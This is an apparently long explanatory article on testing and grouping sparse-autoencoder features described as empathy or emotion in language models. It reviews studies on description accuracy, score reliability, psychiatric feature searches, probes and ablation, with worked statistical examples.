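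The test was applied to an autoencoder with a million features, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Of 10,000 features sampled, 2,061 met the conditions for the test, and 1,347 of these had an interpretability score of at least 0.9. Most of the 1,347 were reliable, but 82 (6 percent) were active on at most half of the new texts, including 23 that were active on at most a fifth.

The new texts might have been bad imitations, so Tian and colleagues asked people to judge 62 texts that had failed to activate their features. The judges, who included at least one of the researchers, didn't know which texts were real examples. They called 79 percent of the failed texts and 83 percent of the real ones indistinguishable from the feature's examples. The low scores therefore come mostly from the features rather than from bad imitations.

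One known cause of low sensitivity is absorption. If an autoencoder has a feature for mathematics and another for algebra, the pressure to use few features can leave the mathematics feature inactive on algebra. A general condolence feature might likewise be inactive on condolences for pets because a narrower feature activates instead. Counting condolences with the general feature would miss these, and "condolences" would be a misleading description even if every example that activated the feature was a condolence. Average sensitivity was lower in larger autoencoders, at 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million features compared with 0.92 to 0.94 for those with 65,000.

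These averages are far above the clarity scores that Puri and colleagues found for Neuronpedia's descriptions, although both teams studied autoencoders from the same collection. The scales, layers and selections of features differ, so the gap can't be measured exactly. Still, texts modelled on examples usually activated the feature, while texts written from descriptions often didn't, which suggests the descriptions are a bigger problem than the features. In Tian and colleagues' early trials, adding a description to the prompt also made the new texts less likely to activate the feature.

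Their averages leave out many features that could matter for empathy. To be included, a feature had to be active at least 15 times in two million tokens and stay active on at least 90 percent of its examples after the researchers shortened them. These requirements excluded 79 percent of the features in the million-feature autoencoders, probably including those that depend on something the user said several messages earlier.

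### Near misses for an empathy description

A random snippet that doesn't activate a feature is usually on an unrelated subject, so even a vague description of the feature rules it out. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) instead search for sentences that closely resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature. A description that is too broad fits these too, so it fails. Testing existing methods this way exposed biases that easier tests had missed. The researchers also split each description into components, so that it can cover a feature with several unrelated triggers, and refine it by searching a tree of alternatives. Both changes improved the descriptions.

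In a related experiment, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) test features that seem to represent reasoning. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, they insert tokens typical of reasoning into other text to see whether those tokens activate the feature, and use a language model to find counterexamples. The conference version, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, concludes that such features can respond to simple cues that occur alongside reasoning. Empathy also has many such cues. For example, if inserting "so sorry" into a recipe activates a supposed empathy feature, the feature responds to the phrase.

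A description such as "offers of empathy and support" should survive at least the following contrasts.

| Kind of text | Example | Expected activity |
|---|---|---|
| Support without emotion words | "I'll bring dinner round, and you don't have to talk." | Active |
| Emotion words in cold text | "Code 'grief' as 4 and 'sadness' as 5." | Inactive |
| Sympathy as a topic | "The mayor embraced the widow and told her how sorry he was." | Inactive |
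| Politeness | "We're sorry, this item is out of stock." | Inactive |
| Therapy vocabulary | "Module 3 covers validation, attachment and active listening." | Inactive |

Each row tests a rival description. A feature for emotion words would be inactive on the offer of dinner and active on the coding instructions. A feature for compassion as a subject would be active on the mayor, and a feature for polite formulas would be active on the shop's notice. The therapy row matters because a chatbot's training data probably includes a lot of counselling material, so supportive replies and counselling jargon often occur together.

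Suppose a feature is active on 48 of 50 condolences full of emotion words and on none of 50 random snippets. The description "empathy and support" then has a balanced accuracy of 0.98. Now suppose the feature is also active on 6 of 50 supportive replies without emotion words and on 41 of 50 cold texts with them. On these 100 texts, "empathy and support" scores (0.12 + 0.18) / 2 = 0.15, while "emotion words" scores 0.85. These invented numbers show how a nearly perfect score can depend on leaving out the texts that distinguish between two descriptions. Results should therefore be reported separately for each type of text, because an average over mostly easy texts would hide the failure.

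The offer of dinner would be ordinary hospitality if the other person had just moved house, so the test should include the message being answered. It should count the feature's activity only on the reply, because otherwise a feature that responds to the word "died" in the user's message would pass. A stricter version puts the same reply after two messages, one about a death and one about moving house. Since the words of the reply are identical, any difference in the feature's activity on them must come from the preceding message.

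### Stories without emotion words

*AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) provides texts for part of this test. The set contains 192 short stories, each evoking one of eight emotions, such as rage, terror or grief, without naming it or using a close synonym. Each story has a neutral twin with the same characters, setting and approximate length. In one story, a father finds that his daughter's college fund is empty and that his brother signed six withdrawals. In its twin, the fund has grown, and the brother co-signed the original account. The set also has 48 milder stories and 48 vivid descriptions of things like a lathe cutting brass. Researchers can use the descriptions to check whether a feature merely responds to rich detail.

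Keeman checked the stories with a standard emotion classifier. It identified the right emotion in 82.5 percent of ordinary passages with emotion words, but in only 5.2 percent of the keyword-free stories, where chance is 14.3 percent. It labeled most of the stories "disgust", but it rated them as more emotional than their twins (0.44 versus 0.24). The ordinary passages came from a different collection, so emotion words may not account for the whole gap in accuracy, but the stories' vocabulary evidently doesn't reveal the emotion.

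Language models do better on such texts than the classifier. In earlier work by Keeman, probes trained on the activations of six Llama and Gemma models perfectly separated 96 keyword-free stories from neutral ones. The activations therefore contain the information needed to tell them apart. If a feature described as "grief" is inactive on the grief stories, it probably responds to the vocabulary of grief, or to only some kinds of grief.

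Passing the test is less conclusive than failing it, because the stories avoid emotion words but not words for bad events. A simple sentiment dictionary could distinguish the stories from their twins, partly because of words such as "death" and "died". A feature that represents misfortune could therefore pass without representing anyone's feelings.

A more basic limit for empathic communication is that nobody in the stories offers support to anyone. One psychologist wrote all of them, in English and in the third person. They suit tests of a feature that supposedly recognises an emotion, but to test one that supposedly shapes supportive wording, someone would have to write replies. A reply to the father might be "Six withdrawals, and he still sat at your table. I'm free tonight if you want company when you call him." A matched neutral reply might be "Six deposits, and he still co-signs the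 account. I'm free tonight if you want help with the spreadsheet." Both replies make an offer and contain no emotion words, but only the first responds to someone in distress.

### Whether a score can be repeated

Even a well-designed test gives an uncertain result for a single feature. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) scored about 250 features in each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, while changing one part of the procedure at a time. It measured consistency by the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. A value of 1 means every feature kept its score, and values below 0.5 count as poor. Each cell of the table gives the figure for Pythia first.

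| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Explainer model | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Rewording a description hardly changes its scores, except in fuzzing, but drawing new examples from the same corpus changes them a great deal. For simulation, detection and purity, the ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as chance would predict, or less. Averages were much steadier, with Pythia's mean detection score ranging only from 0.655 to 0.688 across four corpora.

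Some of the low values may not mean that the scores are unreliable. A feature specific to computer code should score differently on Wikipedia. The intraclass correlation is also low whenever the features' scores differ little from one another, even if each score is fairly precise. But a researcher who picks the ten best-described empathy features from one run can't assume that the same ten would rank highest in another, and should average scores over several draws before choosing.

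A steady average score is no guarantee either. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), autoencoders with partly random features scored 0.87 for interpretability, nearly as high as the 0.90 for fully trained ones.

### When the explainer and the judge share a bias

Dugan and colleagues use the same Gemini model to write descriptions and to test them, as do van der Ben and colleagues in most of their experiments. Any peculiarity in how the model uses words therefore affects both steps. Suppose the model counts every polite stock phrase as empathy. It might describe a politeness feature as "empathy and support" and then, as judge, correctly predict that the feature is active on "We're sorry, this item is out of stock". The description would get a high score because the model uses "empathy" the same way in both roles, but it would mislead a person reading it.

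When the judge model also decides which texts express the concept, a bias in that model changes the standard the description is tested against. In an example from Puri and colleagues, a model might describe a feature for a concept in English texts by naming only the concept, but add the language when the same kind of feature responds to texts in another language. A judge with the same bias would not detect that the description of the English feature is too broad.

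Using a judge from another company helps. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro score each explanation separately and kept the lower score, partly because models tend to favour their own writing. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between the resulting scores and two people's ratings was 0.76 for explanations of a component and 0.8 for explanations of a whole task. Those explanations concerned small algorithms, such as counting and sorting, for which the researchers knew the right answer. Agreement about empathy would probably be lower, since even experts on supportive communication often disagree about it. Models from different companies also learn from much of the same text, so two judges can still make the same mistake.

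In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 to explain the parts of circuits, which are groups of components that together perform a task. They had GPT-5 compare the agent's explanations with published ones, and the agent did fairly well. But when they asked Claude about one well-known circuit without letting it run experiments, it listed the components and their functions from memory. GPT-5 also showed signs of having memorized that circuit. For another circuit, Claude could guess a plausible answer from the task alone.

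The published explanations were also not always a reliable standard. Earlier researchers had described one component as attending to the previous token, but in a check on 150 ordinary texts, that token received the most attention in only 42 percent of cases. The evaluation also compared only final answers, so good experiments earned no credit. A simpler system that was given a fixed set of results and couldn't test its guesses scored about as well as the agent.

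Guessing is a bigger risk for feature descriptions than memorisation, because autoencoder features are too numerous and obscure for a model to have memorised many of them. Given a few snippets about a charity or a hospital, a model can write "empathy and support for others" without using the information about which tokens activate the feature.

To test whether their agent relied on evidence, Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. Its accuracy held up until more than 70 percent of the results were shuffled, then fell sharply, so the agent was not working from memory alone. A researcher could check the description of feature 2403 in a similar way, by giving the explainer model the same snippets twice, once with the real active tokens marked and once with random words marked. If the model writes "empathy and support for others" both times, the description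 comes from the subject of the snippets and not from the feature's activity.

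## Grouping a model's features into empathy categories

To describe how a chatbot represents empathy, researchers have to find the relevant features among many thousands, sort them into categories and count them. In *M-AIDE*, Mirnateghi, Tahir and colleagues (2025) present an agentic framework that automates most of the manual inspection. They applied it to therapeutic dialogue to look for features that match psychological categories of empathy. They report a gradient from mostly low-level features in early layers to distinct empathy features in deeper ones.

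The full paper requires a subscription. Its public abstract doesn't identify the language model, the type of feature or the categories, and it reports no counts by layer and no test of the classifications. A count of empathy features depends heavily on how a study selects and sorts them, so the gradient is hard to evaluate without these details.

### From dialogues to a count

A study of this kind needs roughly six steps.

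1. Choose a model, some of its layers and a set of dialogues.
2. Pair each empathic reply with a neutral one that answers the same message at about the same length.
3. Run both replies through the model and the autoencoder, and keep the features that are more active on the empathic replies.
4. Have an explainer model describe these features, and test the descriptions on new text.
5. Assign each feature to an empathy category, or to none.
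6. Count the features in each category at each layer.

The pairs in step 2 exclude features that respond only to the subject. Suppose a user writes that their dog has died and asks how to cancel the insurance. "I'm so sorry. One phone call will cancel it, whenever you feel ready" and "Thank you. One phone call will cancel it, any day before the 30th" are about the same policy, so a feature for insurance should be about equally active on both. A feature for the word "sorry" would still be included. Keeman removed such cues from stories about emotions by avoiding emotion words, and the same could be done for replies.

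Step 3 needs one number per reply. Averaging a feature's strength over the tokens keeps long replies from scoring higher just for being long, but it dilutes a feature that is active on a single word. Taking the highest strength has the opposite fault. For each pair, let d be the strength on the empathic reply minus the strength on the neutral one. A common test statistic is

t = d̄ / (s / √n)

where d̄ is the average of d over n pairs and s is its standard deviation.

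Testing thousands of features produces many false alarms. If an autoencoder has 16,384 features and none is related to empathy, about 819 would still pass a 5 percent significance threshold. A simpler rule is to keep only features that are more active on the empathic reply in every pair. With 10 pairs, a feature equally likely to be more active on either reply has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing, so about 16 features would pass by luck. With 20 pairs, the expected number falls to 0.016. These figures assume that every feature is active on at least one reply in each pair. Most features aren't, so a real study needs far more pairs.

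Step 5 needs a "none" option, because a classifier that has to choose between cognitive, affective and motivational empathy will assign even a feature for polite apologies to one of them. Step 6 may count one concept as ten features, because the residual stream carries information from layer to layer and autoencoders at ten layers may each have a feature for that concept.

### Three grouping rules

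The most obvious way to group features is by description. A person or a language model reads each description and picks a category, much as Kumar and colleagues did for their 128 message themes. The result depends on which description they read. For one feature in layer 24 of Google's Gemma 2 2B, Neuronpedia lists three descriptions, each written by a different explainer model: "descriptions related to emotional expressions and personality traits", "positivity or high energy" and "energetic or lively states". Only the first would turn up in a search for "emotion". But the tokens the feature promotes most are "energetic", "lively" and "energized", which fit the other two descriptions better.

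A second rule compares the features' directions. The cosine similarity of two directions u and v is

cos(u, v) = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity between two features' directions is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Features with similar directions change the activations in similar ways, so they tend to promote the same tokens.

A third rule groups features that are active in the same texts. One measure of this is the phi coefficient:

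φ = (m₁₁m₀₀ − m₁₀m₀₁) / √(m₁. m₀. m.₁ m.₀)

Here m₁₁ is the number of texts in which both features are active, m₀₀ the number in which neither is, and m₁₀ and m₀₁ the numbers in which only one is. The four terms under the root are the numbers of texts in which each feature is active and inactive. A value of 1 means the two features are active in exactly the same texts, and 0 means they are independent.

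Suppose that, in 1,000 conversations, a feature for condolences is active in 40, a feature for funeral arrangements is active in 50, and both are active in 30. Then φ = (30 × 940 − 10 × 20) / √(40 × 960 × 50 × 950), or about 0.66. The following table compares the condolence feature with the funeral feature and two others. The numbers in this example and the table are invented.

| Compared with condolences | Description | Cosine similarity | φ |
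|---|---|---|---|
| Compassion as a virtue | Also mentions sympathy | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Polite apologies | No mention of sympathy | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| Funeral arrangements | No mention of sympathy | 0.05 | 0.66 |

Each of the three rules groups the condolence feature with a different feature, and none of the resulting groups is a category of empathy. Grouping by description puts it with a feature for talk about compassion. Grouping by direction puts it with a feature for messages like "We're sorry, this item is out of stock", because both features promote words like "sorry". Grouping by joint activation puts it with a feature for mentions of flowers and the time of the funeral service.

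Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, compared the second and third rules on an autoencoder with about 16,000 features, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They ran 50,000 documents through the model and recorded which features were active in the same 256-token block. When they divided the features into two groups by joint activation, one group was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three groups, the English group split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers.

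Grouping by direction agreed with these groupings far more than chance would allow, by 954 standard deviations when phi was the measure. That rules out coincidence but doesn't measure how closely the groupings match, and the agreement holds for coarse groups. A category such as affective empathy might contain a few dozen features, and at that scale the two rules could easily disagree, as they do in the invented example.

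Joint activation also depends on the length of text over which it is measured. Measuring it over blocks of 256 tokens tends to group features that occur in the same kind of document, so an empathy feature could end up in a group for chat. Measuring it over single tokens can separate features that belong together, because an autoencoder can use only a few features per token and seldom uses two for nearly the same thing. For example, a feature for condolences about pets and another for condolences about people might almost never be active on the same token, so the rule would separate them.

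Only the description rule groups features by meaning, so a study of psychological categories needs it. The other two rules are more useful as checks. Feature 2140 in layer 15 of Gemma 2 2B shows why a check is needed. Neuronpedia describes it as "expressions of understanding and empathy towards others' perspectives and feelings", which sounds like cognitive empathy. But most of the recognisable words it promotes are forms of "appreciate" and "understand", which are also common in customer service phrases such as "I understand your concern" and "we appreciate your patience". If the features closest to it in direction represented polite formulas, cognitive empathy would be a doubtful category for it.

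### The base rate of empathy features

Even an accurate classifier can produce a list of empathy features that is mostly wrong, because so few features concern empathy. For example, many of the 16,384 features in a map by Google's PAIR research group concern computer code.

Suppose that 40 of 16,384 features concern empathy. A classifier finds 90 percent of those and wrongly accepts 1 percent of the rest.

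| | Number of features | Accepted as empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Concern empathy | 40 | 36 |
| Don't concern empathy | 16,344 | about 163 |
| Total | 16,384 | about 199 |

Of the 199 "empathy features", 36 (18 percent) are real. The same classifier would be about 95 percent accurate on a test set of 50 empathy features and 50 others, so someone who tested it that way might expect the list to have far fewer false positives.

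Reducing wrong acceptances helps far more than finding the last few real features. Finding all 40 would raise the share of accepted features that are real to only 20 percent, while lowering the rate of wrong acceptances from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would raise it to 69 percent.

Selecting features by their activity before classifying them, as in step 3, also helps, though less than it might seem, because the features that are more active on empathic replies probably include those most likely to fool a classifier, such as politeness, apology and talk about feelings. Suppose the selection leaves 400 candidates, including 36 of the 40 real empathy features. If the classifier still wrongly accepted only 1 percent of the other 364, about 90 percent of its list would be right. If it wrongly accepted 20 percent of them, the list would contain 32 right and 73 wrong, so only 31 percent would be right.

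Researchers can estimate what share of the accepted features are real by checking a random sample by hand. Estimating how many real features the classifier missed is much harder. In the first example, it rejected about 16,185 features, 4 of them wrongly, and a random sample of 500 of these would have an 88 percent chance of containing none of the four.

### Early and deep layers

Wrong acceptances can also create or hide a gradient across layers. Suppose that neither layer 2 nor layer 20 has any empathy features, but the classifier wrongly accepts 0.5 percent of features at layer 2 and 1.5 percent at layer 20. The study would report 82 empathy features in the early layer and 246 in the deep one. The error rates could plausibly differ this way because early features often respond to particular words, and a description like "the word 'sorry'" is easier to reject than "expressions of concern".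 Wrong acceptances can also make a real difference look small. If layer 2 had no empathy features and layer 20 had 40, the classifier from the table would accept about 164 and 199.

Still, other research makes a gradient like the one in *M-AIDE* plausible. *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* (Shu, Singh and ElSherief, 2026) found three phases in how models infer an emotion from a text, with emotion features appearing only in the last. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) complicates this account. It tested six models on texts with emotion words and stories without them, and concluded that there are two mechanisms. One detects whether a text is emotional and is already present in early layers. The other distinguishes between eight emotions, develops in the middle and later layers, and depends more on the size of the model.

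An early layer may contain information about distress without having a feature for any particular kind of empathy. Whether a study counts that information as "low-level" depends on its categories. Descriptions are a poor guide to a feature's level because they can make an early feature sound like one from a deep layer. For example, Neuronpedia describes a feature in layer 2 of Gemma 2 2B as "emotional responses and personal reflections related to mental health", but a feature that early may respond only to a few words that are common in such passages.

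### When a search finds no features

*pSAE-chiatry* (2024) combines sparse autoencoders with psychiatric expertise to look for features related to mental health in 25 layers of Gemma 2 2B. Its author was concerned about chatbots that fail to recognise psychiatric emergencies. The search found 29 features related to suicide and 42 related to sadness, but none related to mania or paranoia. The author takes this absence to suggest "critical gaps" in the model's ability to handle complex psychiatric symptoms.

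Some evidence supports the features that the search found. One suicide-related feature was more active on prompts about suicide than on prompts about homicide, which is a better comparison than random text because both subjects involve violent death. Amplifying a suicide-related feature also changed the model's behaviour. The totals are less informative, because 29 features over 25 layers is little more than one per layer, and some may be the same concept recurring at different depths.

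The absence of features for mania and paranoia has at least three explanations besides a gap in the model.

A keyword search of feature descriptions can miss a relevant feature if its description uses other words. One feature in Gemma 2 27B has the description "delusions and hallucinations" on Neuronpedia, but the two tokens it promotes most are "paranoid" and "paranoia". A search for "paranoia" would miss it. A search can also return a feature whose relevance is unclear. One feature in another set for Gemma 2 2B has the description "bipolar", but the tokens it promotes are mostly fragments of code, which don't show whether it concerns the disorder, a kind of transistor or the Cold War.

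The concept may also be part of a broader feature. Neuronpedia describes a feature in layer 6 of Gemma 2 2B, the model that *pSAE-chiatry* examined, as "mentions of mental health conditions and their associated symptoms". The feature promotes "depression" most strongly (1.00) and "bipolar" almost as strongly (0.91). Bipolar disorder involves episodes of mania, so this feature may well carry information about mania. A researcher who categorized it under depression or general mental health would still record no features for mania.

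Finally, the autoencoder may have failed to learn a feature for something the model can recall. Templeton and colleagues found that Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, but their largest autoencoder, with 34 million features, had features for only about 60 percent of them. A 16,384-feature autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B has far less capacity.

A search can also miss a feature. If it has a 60 percent chance of finding each feature, and the autoencoder has two for mania, it will miss both 16 percent of the time, assuming the misses are independent.

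Neuronpedia lists a paranoia feature in layer 1 of another model, Llama 3.1 8B, described as "terms and expressions related to feelings of paranoia and suspicion". This shows that automated descriptions can name the concept, but not that Gemma 2 2B has such a feature.

A more direct way to test for a concept is to look for it in a model's activations without using an autoencoder's features. *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (Cadile, 2025) did this for the willingness to give up efficiency at a task to meet someone's needs. It used pairs of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the activations of three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. At the best layer, the direction separated empathic from non-empathic text almost perfectly, with an AUROC between 0.996 and 1. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen empathic text scores higher than a randomly chosen non-empathic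 one. One of the models had no safety training, so the direction doesn't seem to depend on such training. These high scores need the same scrutiny as a feature's scores, since the contrasting texts may differ in vocabulary as well as in empathy.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of psychopathological computations in large language models*, instead changed the autoencoder. They object that ordinary autoencoders offer no way to isolate symptoms chosen beforehand. Theirs works on the average activation of a sentence, and it reserves twelve features for twelve symptoms of depression and mania, including manic mood and grandiosity. Its loss has three parts:

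loss = reconstruction error + classification error + sparsity penalty

The classification error is small only if each reserved feature is active on sentences that people or models have labelled with its symptom. The researchers trained such autoencoders for twelve models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families. The reserved features were more active on texts in which their symptoms were more intense.

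None of these models is Gemma 2 2B, so that model may still have the gap that *pSAE-chiatry* suggests. The method also can't show that a model uses "mania" as a separate unit, because the labels force the autoencoder to find the best available direction. Lee and colleagues accept this and don't require their features to be natural units. But the result shows that researchers can measure a symptom without waiting for a feature to emerge on its own.

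Finding a clear mania feature would not show whether a chatbot can handle a manic user. The feature might be active on the word "manic" in a textbook but inactive on "I haven't slept since Sunday and I've just put our savings into a racehorse." Testing how the chatbot responds to that message requires sending it and reading the reply.

### Emotion features that could not overlap

*LLM Emotions*, a 2026 study of Google's Gemma 3 1B, reports an unusually clean grouping. Its author had the model write two stories for each of twelve emotions, such as happy, tense, sad and calm, without naming the emotion or using a direct synonym. The author then trained a TopK autoencoder on the 14,252 activations from these stories at layer 13 of 26. The autoencoder had 2,304 features, 32 of them active per token.

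The average feature strengths for any two emotions were very similar, with a cosine similarity between 0.95 and 0.99. When the author kept only "exclusive" features and calculated the similarity again, it was exactly 0.0000 for every pair. The study concludes that each emotion has its own set of features, which no other emotion activates.

The selection rule guaranteed that the cosine similarities would be zero. For each pair of emotions, the author kept only features that were active at least once in the stories for one emotion and never in the stories for the other. Every remaining feature therefore has a strength of zero for one of the two emotions. Cosine similarity multiplies each feature's two strengths and adds up the products, which are all zero here.

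An example with four features makes this concrete.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 1 | 0 | 6 | 9 | |
| Sad | 0 | 1 | 6 | 9 | 117 / 118 = 0.99 |
| Happy, exclusive features only | 1 | 0 | – | – | |
| Sad, exclusive features only | 0 | 1 | – | – | 0 |

The result provides no evidence about emotions. The same calculation would give zero for stories about trains and stories about boats, or for two halves of the same story, as long as each half had a feature the other lacked. It would also give zero if the emotion labels were shuffled.

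The rule compares only two emotions at a time, so it also doesn't support the stronger conclusion that no other emotion activates an emotion's exclusive features. A feature active on happy and excited stories but not on sad ones counts as exclusive to happy when happy is compared with sad, and as exclusive to excited when excited is compared with sad, even though both emotions activate it. The study found that some pairs of emotions shared more than 1,700 of the 2,304 features. Shu and colleagues found that emotions share some features while others are specific to one emotion, which is more plausible.

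Many of the exclusive features may have nothing to do with emotion, because each emotion has only about 1,190 tokens. A feature that is active at random on one token in a thousand has about a 30 percent chance (0.999¹¹⁹⁰) of staying inactive through all the stories for one emotion. Its chance of being active for one of two emotions and inactive for the other is then 42 percent (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). With two stories per emotion, a feature could also be exclusive to "sad" because one of the sad stories mentions a hospital.

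Some of the study's other results were not guaranteed. In the original activations, after subtracting the average, the vectors for sad and depressed were similar (0.61) and those for relaxed and tense were opposed (−0.58). The two directions along which the twelve emotions varied most accounted for 55 percent of the variation between them. These directions corresponded roughly to pleasantness and intensity, the two dimensions along which psychologists have long arranged emotions. These results are better evidence of an orderly representation of emotion than the zeros are, though they rest on 24 stories and don't depend on the autoencoder.

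The steering results are harder to interpret. With a single neutral prompt, pushing the model one standard deviation towards pleasantness raised the measured pleasantness of its activations from 0.08 to 0.11, but half that push lowered it to 0.01. Removing half of the existing pleasantness component should have brought the value closer to zero, but raised it to 0.73. The author attributes this to a hidden negative bias in the prompt, but random variation between generated stories seems at least as likely. Repeating each condition many times would show which explanation is right.

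A fair test of exclusive features would select them on one set of stories, count how often they stay exclusive on another, and compare the result with that for shuffled labels. The study has two stories per emotion, so its author could start with the existing data. An autoencoder trained on more than 24 stories would also help. Neuronpedia's *gemma-3-1b* page lists one with about 16,000 features for the same layer, released in December 2025. It belongs to a collection that, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* announcement, resolves certain flaws in the earlier Gemma autoencoders.

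## Whether a described feature shapes the model's reply

Suppose a user writes, "My dog died this morning. How do I cancel his insurance?" and a chatbot answers, "I'm so sorry. You can cancel by phone, and they'll refund the unused months." A feature described as "empathy and support for others" is active just before the answer. Someone who calls this feature important could mean any of three things:

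1. The activations contain readable information about the user's grief.
2. The model uses this information to compute something.
3. The information produces the condolence at the start of the answer.

A model can hold information without using it. It can also use information about grief to keep its reply short or leave out a joke, but produce the condolence through a simpler rule, such as writing "I'm so sorry" after any message that contains "died".

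| Test | What a positive result supports | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Information about the emotion is readable | The probe may rely on vocabulary, or on information that the model ignores |
| Ablation | The measured output depends on the feature | A second route can hide the feature's role, and general damage to the model can look like one |
| Steering | Adding the direction is enough to change the measured output | The added amount may be far above normal, and the model may usually produce the output in another way |

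The choice of which output to measure matters as much as the choice of test. If ablating a feature leaves a model unable to name the user's emotion, then naming the emotion depends on that feature, but the model's ability to comfort the user may not depend on it.

### Reading emotion from activations

Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, used probes instead of an autoencoder to study a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They took 400 short descriptions of situations for each of ten emotions, averaged the model's activations over each description, and trained a probe at every layer to identify the emotion. The best probe, at layer 11, correctly classified 63.6 percent of new descriptions.

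Guessing, which would give 10 percent, is too easy a comparison. A classifier using only weighted word counts got 54.6 percent, and a probe on the tokens' starting lists of numbers, before any layer had changed them, got 54.5 percent. The layer 11 probe got about 72 more of the 800 test descriptions right than the word-count classifier. Its advantage depended on which emotions were compared. It told sad from hopeful 97.5 percent of the time, against 88.1 percent for the word-count classifier, but was slightly worse at telling afraid from terrified.

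The researchers then had the model answer 200 opening messages. Emotion-related tokens in the messages received 1.89 times as much attention as the other tokens. This ratio may overstate how much the model attends to emotion, because the other tokens include words like "the" and "my". The prompt also asked the model to reply and then rate how emotional the situation was, which may have increased its attention to emotion compared with an ordinary conversation.

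The average cosine similarity between the activations and the direction for the user's emotion was 0.239 for messages and 0.125 for replies. It fell most for furious users and rose slightly for grateful ones. The fall doesn't mean that the model stopped representing the user's emotion, because a good reply to a furious person isn't furious. Bollepally and colleagues suggest that the model may be responding calmly, as a good listener would, or may simply favour positive language. They call their findings correlational.

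Cadile's probe for empathy, which also used no autoencoder, was almost perfect, but it is unclear what it detected. Two language models wrote 50 pairs of texts about five scenarios, including one with a suicidal person. In each pair, one text followed instructions to put human wellbeing first and the other to put efficiency first. The probe's direction was the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of text. It was calculated from 35 pairs and tested on the other 15.

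Vocabulary might explain the high scores. Cadile removed 41 words such as "empathy" and "compassion" from the test texts, and the probe for Microsoft's Phi-3 still separated the empathic texts from the efficiency texts perfectly. But the efficiency texts presumably kept their own telltale words, such as "objective". Cadile also tried 100 random directions. Their average AUROC was 0.5, as expected, but one in twenty reached about 0.86 or more. The two kinds of text evidently differ in so many ways that even a random direction sometimes separates them well.

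Cadile suggests that the direction may measure "absence of task focus", because all the scores were negative and the empathic texts' scores were only less so. The negative scores are weak evidence for this, since the zero point depends on the model's average activation, which Cadile didn't subtract. A better reason to doubt what the direction measures is that the instructions for the texts changed both concern for people and focus on the task.

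On 12 texts written by Phi-3, the Phi-3 probe's scores had a correlation of 0.71 with human ratings of empathy. Cadile reports almost no cross-model agreement on the same texts (−0.06 for Qwen and 0.18 for Dolphin, a Llama model without safety training), and attributes this to each model representing empathy along a different direction. But the three models' activations have different numbers of dimensions, so each probe must have used its own model's activations. If all three probes measured empathy, their scores should agree even if the directions differ. Either some of them measure something else, or 12 texts are too few to tell.

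Sparse autoencoder features also contain readable information about emotion. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, collected up to ten words for each of 26 emotions in English and Chinese. They recorded which features were active on these words in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, and used feature strengths to predict how pleasant and how intense people had rated 13,915 English and 11,310 Chinese words. Features active on emotion words in both languages predicted the ratings about as well as all the features together, and much better than features active on neither set of emotion words. Predictive models trained on the ratings in one language also predicted those in the other, though less accurately.

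The English set for one Gemma autoencoder contained 8,249 features, about half of the total, which is too many to call them all emotion features. Features outside both sets may have predicted the ratings poorly simply because they are seldom active on single words of any kind.

### Features that change a model's emotion judgements

*Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* tests whether models use such features. Shu and colleagues gave seven Gemma and Llama models 9,870 short texts whose writers had reported their own emotions. Each prompt ended with "the emotion implied is:", and the researchers compared each model's scores for six possible next words: anger, joy, sadness, fear, surprise and disgust. They selected features in five steps.

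1. At every layer, they recorded which features were active on the prompt's last token, and dropped those active on less than 1 percent of the texts.
2. For each emotion, they kept the 10 percent of features with the highest average strength on texts with that label.
3. They ablated each remaining feature by itself and measured the change in the score for the emotion word.
4. They kept the features whose effects were concentrated on particular emotions.
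5. They ablated the most influential of these together, in sets of increasing size, and kept the smallest set at which the combined effect levelled off.

For the fourth step, they calculated a normalized entropy:

pₑ = |wₑ| / Σ |w|

H = −Σ pₑ log pₑ / log 6

Here wₑ is the change the ablation causes in the score for emotion e, and both sums run over the six emotions. If an ablation changes only the score for fear, H is 0. If it changes all six scores equally, H is 1. If it changes anger and disgust equally and nothing else, H is log 2 / log 6, or 0.39. The researchers used a statistical model to divide the features into a low-H group and a high-H group, and kept the low-H group. A feature that affects the scores for two emotions could therefore still count as selective.

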